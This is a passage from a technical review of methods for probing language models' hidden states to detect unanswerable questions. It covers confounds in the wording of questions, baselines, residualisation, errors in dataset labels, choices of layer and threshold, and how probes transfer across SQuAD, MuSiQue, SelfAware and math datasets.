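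Minimal pairs still have two problems. First, the edit can reveal the label. If the unanswerable math problems always have one number fewer, or the editor always writes "some", a probe can succeed by counting numbers or detecting that word. Second, minimal pairs are hard to write for some kinds of unanswerable questions. Deleting the number of pens from a math problem is easy, but there is no obvious small edit that turns "Did we invent math or discover it?" into a question with a settled answer. Kamiński and colleagues say that a dataset of unknowable questions with matched wording is still needed.

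When the wording is fixed, the names in the question can reveal the label instead. Wagner built one set of questions from templates, with real, prominent countries in the answerable questions and invented countries in the unanswerable ones. A probe could succeed on this set by detecting unfamiliar names. In another set, the difficult items were about real places that small models know little about, such as the capital of Nauru. Because these places are also less famous, Wagner repeated the test for capitals on 30 groups of items matched by population. A measure of prominence did no better than chance on these groups, while the internal signal still reached an AUROC of 0.96. This is good evidence that fame does not explain the signal, but the question about Nauru has an answer, so the test concerns gaps in the model's knowledge rather than unanswerability.

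### What shuffled labels can rule out

Testing on new questions guards against a probe that has memorised its training labels, but mistakes in the procedure can still inflate the score. For example, a researcher might choose the best of 40 layers using the test results.

To check for such mistakes, the researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire procedure, and scores the probe against the shuffled labels. The probe now has nothing to learn, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5. Kamiński and colleagues got 0.47 to 0.52 across six models and six datasets.

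The shuffled-label test makes it unlikely that the high scores came from overfitting or from the choice of layer. It cannot show whether the probes relied on wording, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to wording as well as to answerability. A probe that only recognised the philosophical tone of SelfAware's unanswerable questions would also pass.

### A baseline on the prompt, and the cutoff confound

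Some researchers test whether models can distinguish questions they can answer from questions they can't by asking about events before and after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. The later questions have answers, but those answers shouldn't be in the training data. If the earlier questions are easy, the label "answered correctly" is almost the same as the label "before the cutoff". A probe trained to predict correct answers may then detect only that a question mentions a later date, such as 2025.

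Kazei (2026) addressed this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* with ConfabQA, a dataset of 784 questions. It has 143 questions about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 488 about later events, and 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those about later events. With the obscure questions included, a date before the cutoff no longer guarantees a correct answer.

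Kazei then compared each probe with four baselines that don't use the hidden states. The first used TF-IDF, and the second used simple properties of the question, including its length, the year it mentions and the number of capitalised words. The third added the subject area to these properties, and the fourth also added the annotator's label for how hard the question should be. A probe is evidence about the model only if it beats the best baseline. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-1.7B.

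| What the classifier predicts | Always guessing the commoner class | Best baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after the cutoff | 62.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, late questions only | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 |

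The probe for correct answers beats the best baseline by 2.4 points, much less than its 12.4-point lead over always guessing the more common class. On the obscure questions, it does worse than the best baseline. Even the 2.4-point lead is doubtful, because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers for the probe but only the best of four baselines, which slightly favours the probe.

Hidden states can still encode whether the model will be right. On two other datasets of factual questions, predictions from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points. We needed the baselines to distinguish this strong result from the weak one.

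The probe for refusals does better. Qwen3-1.7B refused only late questions, so the cutoff could have explained the result. When Kazei kept only the late questions, the probe's lead grew from 7.4 to 9.6 points. On all the questions, the lead was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits. But these probes predict whether the model is about to refuse, and a model can refuse a question that has an answer.

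The same confound can easily appear in datasets of unanswerable questions. If the unanswerable class includes questions about future events, the year may reveal the label. It would help to include answerable questions that mention future years, such as "In which year of the 2060s will Halley's Comet return?"

A prompt baseline only rules out the cues it can detect. Kazei acknowledges that the baselines are probably a lower limit on what a text classifier could extract. For example, a bag-of-words baseline can't detect whether the question and the passage share many words, because that requires comparing two parts of the prompt. A hidden state could easily encode this overlap, which would help to separate the NBA question from one whose passage is about basketball. But encoding the overlap wouldn't show that the model had detected that the answer was missing.

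### Questions with misleading wording

A researcher can also write test questions whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports such a test for a different property, the capabilities a request requires. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got every part of the label right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a bag-of-words classifier. On 220 requests with misleading cues, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the bag-of-words classifier's to 39%. The accuracy of a classifier based on sentence embeddings, which represent more of a text's meaning than word counts do, fell to 37%.

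The probe's lead over these baselines doubled from 11 to 22 points, so the probe must have used something besides the cues they could detect. But its accuracy fell by more than a third, which suggests that it relied on surface cues too. The misleading requests may also have been harder in other ways.

The equivalent for answerability would be speculative questions with answers and factual-sounding questions without them. For example, "Which philosopher wrote that we are condemned to be free?" has a known answer, but "How many people sneezed in Paris on 3 May 1820?" doesn't. If a probe trained on SelfAware ranked many such pairs correctly, it would be hard to argue that it had learned only to recognize a question's genre.

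### Removing what the words predict

When a dataset's wording is already flawed, researchers can try to remove its influence from the hidden states. Kamiński and colleagues did this for SelfAware with a method called lexical residualisation:

1. Represent each training question by its TF-IDF numbers.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the hidden state from those numbers.
3. Subtract the predicted state from the real one.
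4. Train the probe on what remains.
5. Apply the same map and the same probe to the test questions.

For example, suppose the map uses only the word "will" and each state has two numbers. With "will", an unanswerable question has the state (5, 2) and an answerable one has (3, 0). Without it, an unanswerable question has the state (2, 3) and an answerable one has (0, 1). The best prediction for each group is its average state, which is (4, 1) with "will" and (1, 2) without it. Subtracting these predictions leaves (1, 1) for both unanswerable questions and (−1, −1) for both answerable ones. The states no longer depend on whether the question contains "will", but they still separate the two classes.

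After residualisation, probes on SelfAware reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the model. The study also reports a separation of 0.98 to 0.99 on the questions that TF-IDF misclassified. Both results suggest that the hidden states contain more information than word counts. The second is weaker evidence because TF-IDF classifies most of SelfAware correctly, which leaves few questions to test.

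The range of 0.81 to 0.92 could overestimate or underestimate what the states encode about answerability. It could be too high because the map removes only what word counts predict linearly. Word order and tone also differ between trivia and philosophy, and those differences can remain after the subtraction. It could be too low because the words are so closely linked to the labels. If every question with "will" were unanswerable and every other question answerable, subtracting each class's average would remove the whole average difference between the classes, including any part due to answerability rather than wording. Kamiński and colleagues accept that the method reduces the confound without removing it.

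### Wrong labels

All these controls depend on correct labels. Lavi and colleagues checked 100 questions that their method had misclassified, 50 from SQuAD 2.0 and 50 from the adapted NQ, with equal numbers from each class. They judged that 26 had the wrong label, 8 in SQuAD and 18 in NQ. Because they checked only apparent errors, 26% is not an estimate of how often the full datasets are mislabeled.

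The method misclassified about 20% of the NQ test questions when the direction came from NQ itself, and 36% of the sampled NQ errors had wrong labels. If the sample is typical, roughly 7% of NQ's test questions have wrong labels that the method contradicted. The same calculation gives 2% to 3% for SQuAD. The check couldn't find wrong labels that the method had reproduced, so the true rates could be higher. They could also be lower, because reviewers who know their method disagrees with a label may be too ready to blame the label. A fairer check would use a random sample of all the questions and hide the method's predictions from the reviewers.

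The higher rate in NQ makes sense given how Slobodkin and colleagues adapted it. They treated a paragraph as not answering the question unless the annotators had marked it as the answer, but an article can answer the same question in more than one paragraph. One item, "Where is the ileum located in the body?", is labeled unanswerable even though its paragraph describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. A probe that classifies this item as answerable is arguably right, but it is scored as wrong.

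Other items are unclear rather than wrong. One passage says that "the city" began to manufacture cars and aircraft, and the question asks about Southampton. The passage never names the city; its name is in the article's title, which the prompt left out. Another question asks "Who was a MAC agent?", but the passage mentions an MCA agent. Strictly, the question is unanswerable, but a helpful reader would assume a typo and answer it.

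Kazei describes similar problems in ConfabQA. An automated audit of the 400 unverified late questions flagged 22 as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise, 43 as ambiguous, and 63 groups as near-duplicates. Kazei hasn't yet verified the audit. Templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?" easily produce near-duplicates, which can end up in both the training and the test set. An early version of the dataset also gave the muon's half-life as 2.197 microseconds, which is its mean lifetime. The half-life is about 1.52 microseconds, so a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

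Random label errors usually lower a probe's score, so they can make a real signal look weaker than it is. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, because a probe can learn them. If annotators consistently overlook answers near the end of long paragraphs, a probe could learn to label questions about long paragraphs unanswerable, and its score would go up on test questions with the same errors.

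## Training a probe and carrying it to new datasets

Once the questions are labelled, a researcher must choose a prompt, a token and a layer, scale the hidden-state values, restrict the probe's weights and set a threshold. Even choices that seem minor can change the result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) implemented one published probing method in 12 ways, all consistent with its written description. Differences between the versions, such as whether they cut off long prompts and which layers they included, explained 27.5% of the variation in scores, far more than differences between models did. Noël was probing for signs that a model recognises an evaluation, but the same choices arise when probing for unanswerable questions.

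### Prompt, token and layer

The instructions around the question should be the same for every item, because any difference in them between the classes would reveal the label. The researcher must also decide whether to tell the model that it may abstain. Models give most of their overconfident answers when they haven't been told this, so a probe meant to catch those answers should also work on prompts that leave it out.

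The researcher then runs the model once on each prompt and saves the hidden states. Kamiński and colleagues saved every layer, which let them compare layers later without rerunning the model. At two bytes per number, saving the hidden states at one token position from all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 0.26 megabytes per question. Saving every position of a 100-token prompt would take 26 megabytes.

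Researchers usually probe the last prompt token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that for truthfulness and sentiment, this token separated the classes better than taking the maximum over all tokens. Counting positions from the end of the prompt causes problems when researchers compare models, because chat templates differ. The fourth token from the end may be a line break in one model and a role label in another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on truth probes, therefore recommends choosing positions by their role in the template.

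The layer is harder to choose, because the test labels must not influence the choice. One solution is to fix the layer in advance, as Sadeghi and Becker did at about 44% of the model's depth (layer 14 of 32, for example). When they later tried ten depths, the AUROC at this depth, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of the best in each of their three models.

Another solution is cross-validation on the training questions, but the validation questions must be hard enough to distinguish the layers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four depths per model in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. When they made questions unanswerable by deleting the passage, the probes scored almost perfectly at every depth. Keeping the original passages, which discuss the right topic but lack the answer, gave a more useful comparison.

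Probes at several layers often do about equally well within one dataset, but the choice of layer can still affect transfer. Kamiński and colleagues first used the layer with the best average within-dataset score across four datasets. At that layer, probes transferred between the math datasets and SQuAD 2.0 had AUROCs of 0.66 or more. Adding two datasets to the average changed the chosen layer in three of the six models, including from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. The lowest AUROC for the same transfers then fell to 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

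### Scaling, weights and threshold

Before training, researchers usually standardise each entry of the hidden state by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, the penalty described below would treat entries differently because of their scale. Scales also vary between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per entry of about 0.01 in a Llama model and several thousand in a Gemma model.

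The averages and standard deviations should come from the training questions only. Kamiński and colleagues kept them fixed when they tested a probe on another dataset. Recomputing them on the new dataset would partly adapt the probe to it, so a researcher who does this should report the adaptation.

Regularisation keeps a probe with thousands of weights from fitting accidents in a few hundred questions. The training rule minimises

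prediction error + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

where λ controls the penalty on large weights. If λ is too small, the probe overfits. If it is too large, the probe may miss useful differences. Kamiński and colleagues tried strengths from 0.0001 to 100 and chose among them by cross-validation within the training data.

The threshold should come from questions used for neither training nor testing. A probability of 0.5 is the simple default. Lavi and colleagues instead chose the threshold that brings the probe closest to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms, which means minimising

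(1 − share of unanswerable questions caught)² + (share of answerable questions flagged)²

This gives the two errors equal weight. A medical assistant might need a lower threshold, because a made-up answer could do more harm than an unnecessary abstention.

The final test should use new articles as well as new questions, since a probe can learn an article's topic. Zhang and colleagues tested on 1,312 SQuAD questions from 164 articles not used in training. For transfer, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a "transfer floor", the score of a wording baseline trained on the source dataset and tested unchanged on the target. For a truth probe trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations, the floor was 0.35, below the chance level of 0.50.

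Wagner tested transfer between two sets of questions whose unanswerable items had no vocabulary or genre in common. A probe trained on SelfAware's philosophical questions scored an AUROC of 0.76 on factual questions about real and invented countries. A probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on the philosophical ones. This suggests that the SelfAware probe detects more than genre, although Wagner ran this test on only one small model.

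### Finding a direction from two averages

Lavi and colleagues use a simpler probe, the mean-difference direction, whose weights are just the average unanswerable state minus the average answerable one. They compute one at every layer and every template token after the question. With 32 layers and five token positions, for example, this would give 160 candidate directions. To choose among them, they add each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position, let the model continue, and record the probability p of "un". This is the first token of "unanswerable", the reply that the prompt requests when the passage has no answer. The candidate's score is the average over the validation questions of

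log(p / (1 − p))

If a candidate raises p from 0.01 to 0.5, this value rises from −4.6 to 0. The candidate with the highest average is selected. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the selected candidate came from layer 16 of 32 and the last prompt token for all four datasets. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48.

A new question's score is the projection of its hidden state onto the winning direction, computed by dividing the direction by its length and taking the dot product with the state. Questions that score above the threshold are classified as unanswerable. Using the sum of the projections onto the two best candidate directions as the score raised the average F1 by less than one point.

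The selection rule uses the wrong criterion for classification. It favors candidate directions that make the model reply "unanswerable", even when the question has an answer. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best changed the output in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. But they compared directions within a layer, while Lavi and colleagues use the rule mainly to choose a layer. The rule still seems to have worked reasonably well, since the selected directions had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.99 on validation questions from their own datasets.

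### Why a simpler direction might transfer better

A mean-difference direction ignores how widely the states vary within each class. A trained linear probe can give less weight to entries that vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker connect the two approaches with

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

Here δ is the mean difference, Σ is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts strongly for the variation, and a very large one leaves only the mean difference. The formula shows how such an adjustment can help or hurt, although it isn't identical to logistic regression.

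Suppose the average answerable state is (0, 0) and the average unanswerable state is (3, 4). Within each class, the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 1 and 16. The fully adjusted direction is proportional to (3/1, 4/16), or (3, 0.25), so it relies mostly on the first number, which varies less. If the states follow normal distributions, the adjusted direction has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the mean difference.

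Suppose a new dataset has the same averages but swapped variances. The adjusted direction still relies on the first number, which is now the noisier one, so its AUROC falls to 0.72, while the AUROC of the mean-difference direction rises to 0.92. A trained probe could therefore outperform the mean difference on the dataset it was trained on but do worse than it on another. Whether this explains the real results is unknown.

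### Results on unseen datasets

Lavi and colleagues tested the two models on SQuAD 2.0, NQ, MuSiQue and RepLiQA. RepLiQA contains questions about documents that people wrote for the dataset, so a model can't have learned the answers elsewhere. They took 4,000 questions from each dataset, half of them unanswerable, and used 1,200 for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The comparison classifier was a logistic regression trained on the combined training and validation questions.

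The paper's main transfer result is that on unseen datasets, recall (the share of unanswerable questions caught) fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points for the classifier but only 7.4 for the direction. Averaging the paper's individual scores gives a fall of 7.9 points for the direction instead of 7.4, with 11.9 for Llama and 3.9 for Gemma.

The table below also gives macro-average F1, which counts both classes equally. The averages for other datasets cover the 12 possible transfers.

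| Score | Llama, same dataset | Llama, other datasets | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, recall | 87.0 | 55.9 | 86.4 | 57.1 |
| Direction, recall | 83.6 | 71.7 | 81.9 | 78.0 |
| Classifier, macro F1 | 86.5 | 65.9 | 87.8 | 68.6 |
| Direction, macro F1 | 83.7 | 69.0 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Direction with new threshold, macro F1 | | 81.8 | | 79.2 |

Recall exaggerates the direction's advantage because a classifier can raise its recall by labeling more questions unanswerable, including answerable ones. On other datasets, the direction leads by 16 to 21 points in recall but only 3 to 4 points in macro F1.

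In Llama, the SQuAD direction flagged 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions as unanswerable, but also 83.6% of the answerable ones. MuSiQue is the only target dataset on which the classifier had a higher average macro F1 than the direction, by about 8 points in Gemma and 12 in Llama.

The high scores on RepLiQA also call for caution, because Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier could predict its labels from the questions alone with an AUROC of 0.982. A direction derived from RepLiQA may therefore reflect the questions' wording. This is less of a concern for the SQuAD direction, which reached a macro F1 of 91.7 on RepLiQA in Llama, because the wording of SQuAD's questions reveals little about their labels.

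### How a threshold can fail while the ranking survives

A mean-difference direction can still rank questions correctly when its threshold no longer works. With the same class averages as before, (0, 0) for answerable and (3, 4) for unanswerable questions, the difference has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). The average scores along this direction are 0 and 5, so the halfway threshold is 2.5.

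Suppose longer passages in a new dataset shift every hidden state by (2, 2). This adds 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 to every score, so the averages become 2.8 and 7.8. Both are above the threshold of 2.5, so the probe flags a typical question of either kind as unanswerable. But the ranking hasn't changed, so raising the threshold to 5.3 restores the original classification.

The real scores fit this pattern. With their original thresholds, the SQuAD direction flagged too many MuSiQue questions, and the MuSiQue direction flagged too few SQuAD questions. In Llama, the MuSiQue direction caught only 18.5% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions. When Lavi and colleagues kept the same direction but chose a new threshold on SQuAD's validation set, it caught 78.1% and wrongly flagged 13%.

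This correction raised the average macro F1 on other datasets to 81.8 in Llama and 79.2 in Gemma. An appendix gives lower scores for the NQ direction in Llama, including 57.9 instead of 77.1 on MuSiQue. With the appendix's values, the Llama average would be about 79.9, still far above the 69.0 before correction.

However, the comparison with the classifier isn't fair after this step, because Lavi and colleagues moved the direction's threshold using 800 labelled questions from the new dataset but left the classifier's threshold alone. They report that the recalibrated direction significantly beat the classifier in 11 of 12 transfers for Llama and 10 of 12 for Gemma. We can't tell from these tests whether the classifier had learned a worse direction or simply had a badly placed threshold.

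There is some evidence that the threshold was a large part of the problem. Kamiński and colleagues' logistic probes transferred between SQuAD and MuSiQue with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90 across six models. If the scores for each class are normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would classify about 70% to 82% of a balanced test set correctly. Lavi and colleagues' uncorrected classifier had a macro F1 of only 44 to 61 on the same two transfers. The models differ, but a recalibrated classifier would probably have been much more competitive.

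Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, tested a mean-difference direction on four passage datasets. They used no labels from the target dataset and set the threshold at the median score of its questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on unseen datasets, from 82.5% to 80.2%. Two trained alternatives, a small network that edits the hidden states and an update to the model's weights, lost 16 and 22 points. But neither alternative had its threshold adjusted to the target data, and neither was a linear probe. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the mean-difference direction transfers well than that trained probes transfer worse.

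The median also works as a threshold only because half the questions in these datasets are unanswerable. If only 10 of 100 questions were unanswerable, a median threshold would still flag 50, including at least 40 answerable ones, even if the ranking were perfect.

Choosing a new threshold can't improve a poor ranking. In the two-number example, if the class averages in the new dataset differed by (4, −3) instead of (3, 4), both would project to the same score, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Zhang and colleagues found a milder loss of this kind. They trained some probes on unanswerable SQuAD questions with their original passages, which lacked the answers, and others on the same questions with the passages deleted. After the same calibration, the probes trained with passages gave the better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.947 versus 0.923 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.934 versus 0.904 in Gemma-2-9B.

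Researchers should therefore report AUROC and the probe's scores at both the original and the recalibrated thresholds. The gap between the scores at the two thresholds shows how much the result depends on information from the new dataset.

### The effect of telling the model to abstain

In all their passage prompts, Lavi and colleagues told the model to check whether the passage could answer the question and to reply "unanswerable" if it couldn't. The direction may therefore track whether the model is about to abstain rather than whether the passage lacks an answer. The selection rule strengthens this concern because it picks the candidate direction that most increases the probability of "un", the start of "unanswerable".

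The direction can't just match the model's final decision. On SQuAD, Llama abstained on 57.3% of the unanswerable questions with this prompt, while the direction flagged 80.3%. Llama therefore answered at least 23% of the unanswerable questions even though the direction flagged them. But like the 2023 probe, the direction might detect a tendency to abstain that was too weak to make the model abstain.

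Luo and colleagues used a different prompt, which asked whether the passage contained enough information and requested "1" for yes or "2" for no. The direction was right 82.5% of the time on its own datasets, compared with 71.3% for the model's replies, so the method probably doesn't need the word "unanswerable" in the prompt. But this prompt also asked the model to judge answerability, so the direction could have detected a tendency to reply "2".

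In the 2023 experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues, the Flan-T5 probe did about as well on SQuAD whether or not the prompt told the model to check if the question was answerable, so the model could encode answerability without that hint. But each prompt had its own probe, and the two probes may have used different directions.

Noël's results show that a direction can be very stable across questions and still change greatly when the researcher rewords the prompt. He created 36 pairs of prompts, one announcing an evaluation and the other suggesting ordinary use, and computed a mean-difference direction from each pair. He compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions from the same prompt pair but different questions had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different prompt pairs had a similarity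 of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

We shouldn't expect the direction to change as much for unanswerable questions. In Noël's experiment, the prompt wording differed between the two classes, so it contributed directly to the difference between their averages. Lavi and colleagues gave both classes the same instructions. If an instruction shifts every state by the same amount, the shift cancels out when we subtract one average from the other. The direction changes only if the instruction affects answerable and unanswerable questions differently, for example by making the model compare the question with the passage more carefully.

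In a closer comparison, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on true and false statements, once with the statements alone and once with an added question about whether they were correct. This instruction was the same for both classes, but it still changed the probes' geometry. The change remained in the relevant layers when both prompts ended in the same punctuation mark. A shared instruction can therefore affect a direction, so its effect isn't guaranteed to cancel out for answerability either.

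A better test would derive the direction with the abstention prompt, freeze it, and measure its AUROC on the same questions with a plain prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends using a frozen direction this way and separating the meaning of an answer from the word that expresses it. For unanswerable questions, half the prompts could ask for "1" when the passage contains the answer and "2" when it doesn't, and the other half could reverse the numbers. A direction that detects only the coming reply would then give the same question opposite scores under the two prompts.

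## Testing whether one signal covers every kind of unanswerable question

A probe that works on questions whose passage lacks the answer may fail on a math problem with a missing number. Most of the transfers in the previous section were between passage datasets, so they didn't test this. If a model represents unanswerability in general, a single direction in its hidden states should identify both kinds, as well as questions with false premises and questions that nobody can answer. Otherwise, the model may have several unrelated signals for the questions people call unanswerable.

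### What a transfer score can show

Most transfer scores are between chance and perfect, and the same score can arise in different ways. Suppose hidden states have three numbers, each with a variance of 1 within each class. The mean difference between the classes is (2, 2, 0) for passage questions and (2, 0, 2) for math problems, so both grounds affect the first number, only the passage ground affects the second, and only the math ground affects the third. If the states are normally distributed, the mean-difference direction from passages has an AUROC of 0.98 on passages and 0.84 on math, where the direction from math has an AUROC of 0.98.

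Suppose instead that the difference for math is (1, 1, 0). The two grounds then share the same direction, but the signal for math is half as strong. The passage direction again gets 0.84 on math, but so does a direction trained on math. We therefore need to compare each transfer score with the score of a probe trained on the target dataset. A large gap suggests that part of the signal is specific to a ground or a dataset, while a small gap is compatible with one shared direction.

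Even a perfect transfer would not show whether the shared number represents unanswerability or something else, such as a failed search of the prompt, an unfamiliar name, or a tendency to abstain.

### From passages to equations and celebrity names

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model using 2,000 SQuAD questions, then tested them on other kinds of questions.

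| Test set | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| IDK, short passages | "Singapore has reported 16 deaths." Where are the deaths? | "Showed the arrest of the prime suspect." Where was the arrest? |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | A question with its own passage | A question with the passage of a similar item |
| Equations | n = 53, v = 90. What is n / v? | n = 17, u = 38. What is n × t? |
| Celebrity names | The age of Gerard Butler | The age of "Tania Scott", a randomly generated name |

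Heindrich and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders as an alternative to linear probes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set, here about 131,000. It is trained without labels, only to reconstruct hidden states accurately from few vectors. Each vector, together with its strength in a given state, is called a feature. Researchers hope that individual features match recognizable properties, such as text in French. To build a probe, the team picked the single feature that best separated SQuAD's two classes, then fitted only a scale and a constant.

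At layer 31, the linear probe classified about 90% of new SQuAD questions correctly, and the best feature classified about 80% correctly. Both did well on the equations, and some features matched the linear probe on IDK. A few features did fairly well on celebrity names, but the linear probe did badly. The SQuAD features did poorly on BoolQ. Most results were worse at layer 20, including those for the equations.

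When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature for each with over 80% accuracy, so the poor results don't mean that the information was missing. But at layer 20, the features that worked well on BoolQ, equations and celebrity names were not the ones they had selected using SQuAD. Combining several SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

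The linear probes were also unstable. Ten probes trained on different samples of SQuAD pointed in similar directions, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Badly placed thresholds could explain some of this variation, but the paper reports accuracy rather than AUROC, so we can't tell how much.

The success on equations may be weak evidence for a general concept. The unanswerable equation above never gives a value for t, and the model can discover this by searching the prompt, much as it would search a passage for the name of a treaty. But it can't determine Tania Scott's age or Gerard Butler's by searching the prompt. It has to recognize the name, so this test is closer to measuring the limits of the model's knowledge. We would expect the pattern of transfer at layer 31 if the SQuAD probe mainly detected failed searches.

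### Six datasets and three grounds

Kamiński and colleagues tested this more systematically, with six open-weight models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and two datasets for each of three reasons a question can be unanswerable. SUM and UMWP cover information missing from a math problem, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue cover information missing from a passage, and SelfAware and KUQ cover questions that nobody can answer, which the researchers call "known unknowns". They trained a logistic probe on each dataset and tested it unchanged on the others.

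| Transfer | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Between SUM and UMWP | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Between the math sets and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Between the math sets and MuSiQue | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| From KUQ to SUM | 0.45 to 0.74 |

Probes transferred between datasets that share a ground in every model and in both directions. Wording probably doesn't explain this, because word counts are weak predictors of the labels in these math and passage datasets. The transfer scores are still below the 0.94 to 0.98 that probes averaged on their own datasets, so some of what each probe learned was specific to its dataset.

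Transfer between math and passages depended heavily on the model and the layer. The scores in the table come from one layer per model, chosen using all six datasets. At the layers chosen earlier from four datasets, transfer between math and SQuAD was at least 0.66. The probe that scored 0.17 ranked most pairs backwards, and reversing its scores would give 0.83. So the math and MuSiQue labels are related in that model, but with the opposite sign from what a shared unanswerability direction would produce.

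The grounds are less uniform than they appear in the table. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) lists five ways in which SUM's creators made problems unanswerable: deleting key information, making it ambiguous, adding unrealistic conditions, introducing unrelated objects, and deleting the question. A problem in which Ana buys −3 pens is arguably closer to a false premise, since it isn't missing any information. A probe could do well on SUM overall but badly on one of these five types.

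### Are known unknowns separate?

The SelfAware probes scored about 0.995 on SelfAware but close to chance on SUM. This looks like strong evidence that the models represent questions with no known answer separately from questions with a missing number.

Before running the comparison, Kamiński and colleagues decided to call the signals dissociated if the average transfer score was at most 0.65 or at least 0.20 below the average within-dataset score. On the first four datasets (SUM, UMWP, SQuAD and SelfAware), four of the six models met this criterion, two of them narrowly. When the researchers chose each probe's layer using only that probe's training dataset, all six met it.

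The verdict is weaker than the word "dissociated" implies. With one layer per model, the average transfer score was 0.72 to 0.83, so no model met the first condition, and the four verdicts were based on the drop alone. Half of the 12 transfers in the average also involve SelfAware, where the wording of the questions reveals most of the labels. The researchers therefore ran further checks on the known unknowns.

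#### Wording

A direction fitted to questions with a strong wording cue can miss a signal they share with other unanswerable questions. Suppose the first number in a hidden state reflects answerability and the second reflects whether a question sounds philosophical, each with a variance of 1 within each class. Suppose also that the class means differ by (2, 6) in SelfAware and by (2, 0) in math. The mean-difference direction from SelfAware then relies mostly on the second number, which is noise for math problems, so its AUROC on math is only 0.67. Using the first number alone would give 0.92.

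Kamiński and colleagues tested this with lexical residualisation, which subtracts the part of each hidden state that word counts predict. The table shows AUROC before and after the subtraction. "Math" is the average of SUM and UMWP, and the SelfAware–KUQ column averages both directions.

| Model | SelfAware to SUM, before | SelfAware to SUM, after | SelfAware to math, after | SelfAware–KUQ, after |
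|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Transfer to SUM improved in every model, and in three it rose from near chance to almost 0.8. Much of the apparent separation in those three models therefore came from the wording of SelfAware.

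The last two columns are a better test of whether known unknowns have their own direction. If they did, a SelfAware probe should work better on KUQ than on math. It worked better on math in both Gemma models, better on KUQ by only about 0.02 in three others, and clearly better on KUQ only in Granite. All six models passed the researchers' original rule, which compared corrected SelfAware–KUQ scores with uncorrected math scores. They note that only four pass when both sets of scores are corrected.

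#### Geometry

The researchers also measured angles between mean-difference directions. In the original coordinates, the angle between the known-unknowns direction and the plane containing the math and passage directions was 5 to 16 degrees larger than the angle between those two directions. Both angles were well above the 14 to 29 degrees between directions from two halves of the same dataset, so sampling noise doesn't explain them.

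But angles depend on how we scale the coordinates. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) are 37 degrees apart. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 and the second has one of 1, dividing by these gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart. Whitening makes this kind of correction for the whole hidden state. After whitening, the extra distance of the known unknowns was between −2.4 and +1.4 degrees. It was reliably negative in three models and reliably positive in none. Even without whitening, replacing SQuAD with MuSiQue reversed the result in both Gemma models.

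After whitening, the direction for known unknowns is no longer farther from the other two than they are from each other. This doesn't show that the three grounds share a direction, because the extra distance would be zero whether all three directions coincided or were perpendicular to one another.

#### Layer and dataset

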